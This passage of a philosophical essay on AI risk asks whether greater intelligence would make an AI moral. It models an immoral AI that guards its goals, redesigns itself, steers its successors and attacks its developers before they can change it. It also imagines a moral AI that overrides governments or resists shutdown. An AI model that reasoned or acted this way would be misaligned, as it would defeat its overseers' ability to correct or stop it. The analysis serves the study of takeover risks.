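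Rushing through the interval to reach a moral threshold would be reckless without good reason to be confident that the threshold exists. If it doesn't, rushing would only give us less time to prepare for a more powerful immoral AI. Stopping below the level at which AI could take over would avoid the danger whether or not there is a threshold, but only for as long as developers everywhere kept to that limit.

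### An AI that does not want to become moral

An AI in the dangerous interval might foresee that greater intelligence would make it moral. It could get the idea from its own research or from what people have written. If it did not already want to be moral, it would have the same reason to avoid becoming moral as to avoid any other change to its final goals.

It would not always refuse. Suppose that crossing the threshold would make a paperclip maximiser k times as productive, and that as a moral agent it would devote a share s of its effort to paperclips, perhaps because people still need some. It expects more paperclips from crossing if

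s × k > 1.

An AI that wants to make paperclips might spend only 1 per cent of its effort on them if it became moral. If becoming moral also made it 10 times as productive, it would make a tenth as many paperclips as before, so it would stay below the threshold. If it became 1,000 times as productive, it would make 10 times as many and so would have reason to become moral.

But the AI would look for ways to become more productive while keeping its goal. It could make more copies of itself, run them faster, or build specialised programs that design factories and have no goals of their own. Each of these would give it more power without making any single agent more intelligent.

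An immoral AI below the threshold might also redesign itself so that moral knowledge would not motivate it. If the universal version of the threshold claim is true, no such design can work above the threshold, so the AI would have to stay below it to remain immoral. If only the typical version is true, an immoral AI might deliberately build an immoral agent above the threshold, because that version covers only the agents that people are likely to build, not the successors that an AI would choose.

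An AI that could not prevent its developers from making it more intelligent might attack sooner. In the removal example, an attack was worth 32 to the AI if it acted immediately and about 40 if it waited five rounds to become stronger, so it waited. Now suppose its developers will make it moral before those five rounds are over. If it waits, it will never attack, and permanent cooperation is worth only 30 by its present standards, so it does better by attacking immediately. It would do the same if it thought the chance of this change was above 80 per cent.

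This behaviour depends on the AI foreseeing the change and being able to resist it. An AI might cross the threshold unexpectedly, as a person might read a book that changes her life. Developers also decide how to train most models, whatever the models' goals are. But this control protects developers less as they hand over more research to AI, because a model that helps build its successor may be able to influence the successor's goals.

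If immoral AIs avoided the threshold and only AIs that already wanted to be moral crossed it, every AI above it would be moral. An observer might also then wrongly conclude that intelligence had made them moral, when they had wanted to be moral before they crossed.

### A moral AI that acts against human interests

Reaching the threshold would not guarantee human safety, since a moral superintelligence might decide that it ought to turn us all into hedonium. In a footnote, Dung says that if human extinction were morally good, "we probably ought not to resist it."

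Even if Dung is right about what would be best, people might still be allowed to defend themselves. Someone who thinks a surgeon should kill one healthy man to save five patients with his organs could also think that the man does nothing wrong by running away. It is less clear whether humanity would have the same excuse, since resisting might prevent an enormous good.

We would also have to decide whether to believe the AI. Suppose half of all superintelligences are moral, and there is a 1 per cent chance that human extinction is good. A moral AI tells us that extinction is good only if that is true. An immoral AI tells us so half the time, whatever the truth, so that we will not resist. We would then hear the claim from a moral AI in 0.5 per cent of cases and from an immoral one in 25 per cent. An AI that made the claim would have only about a 2 per cent chance of being moral, so we should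 resist it unless we had a much better way to check.

Less extreme conflicts are more likely. People in rich countries spend money on holidays when it could save lives in poor ones, and a moral AI might take that money from them. It might refuse to work for an elected government that was fighting an unjust war, or prevent us from switching it off because it could do more good if it kept running. But it might also think people have a right to make their own mistakes, and leave most decisions to us.

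Our treatment of animals could cause a conflict even if the AI thought that animals mattered far less than people. Suppose it gave a pig's death a thousandth as much weight as a human death. We kill more than a billion pigs a year for food, so it would consider this as bad as killing more than a million people a year. Most people would want a moral AI to stop a government that killed a million people a year, by force if necessary.
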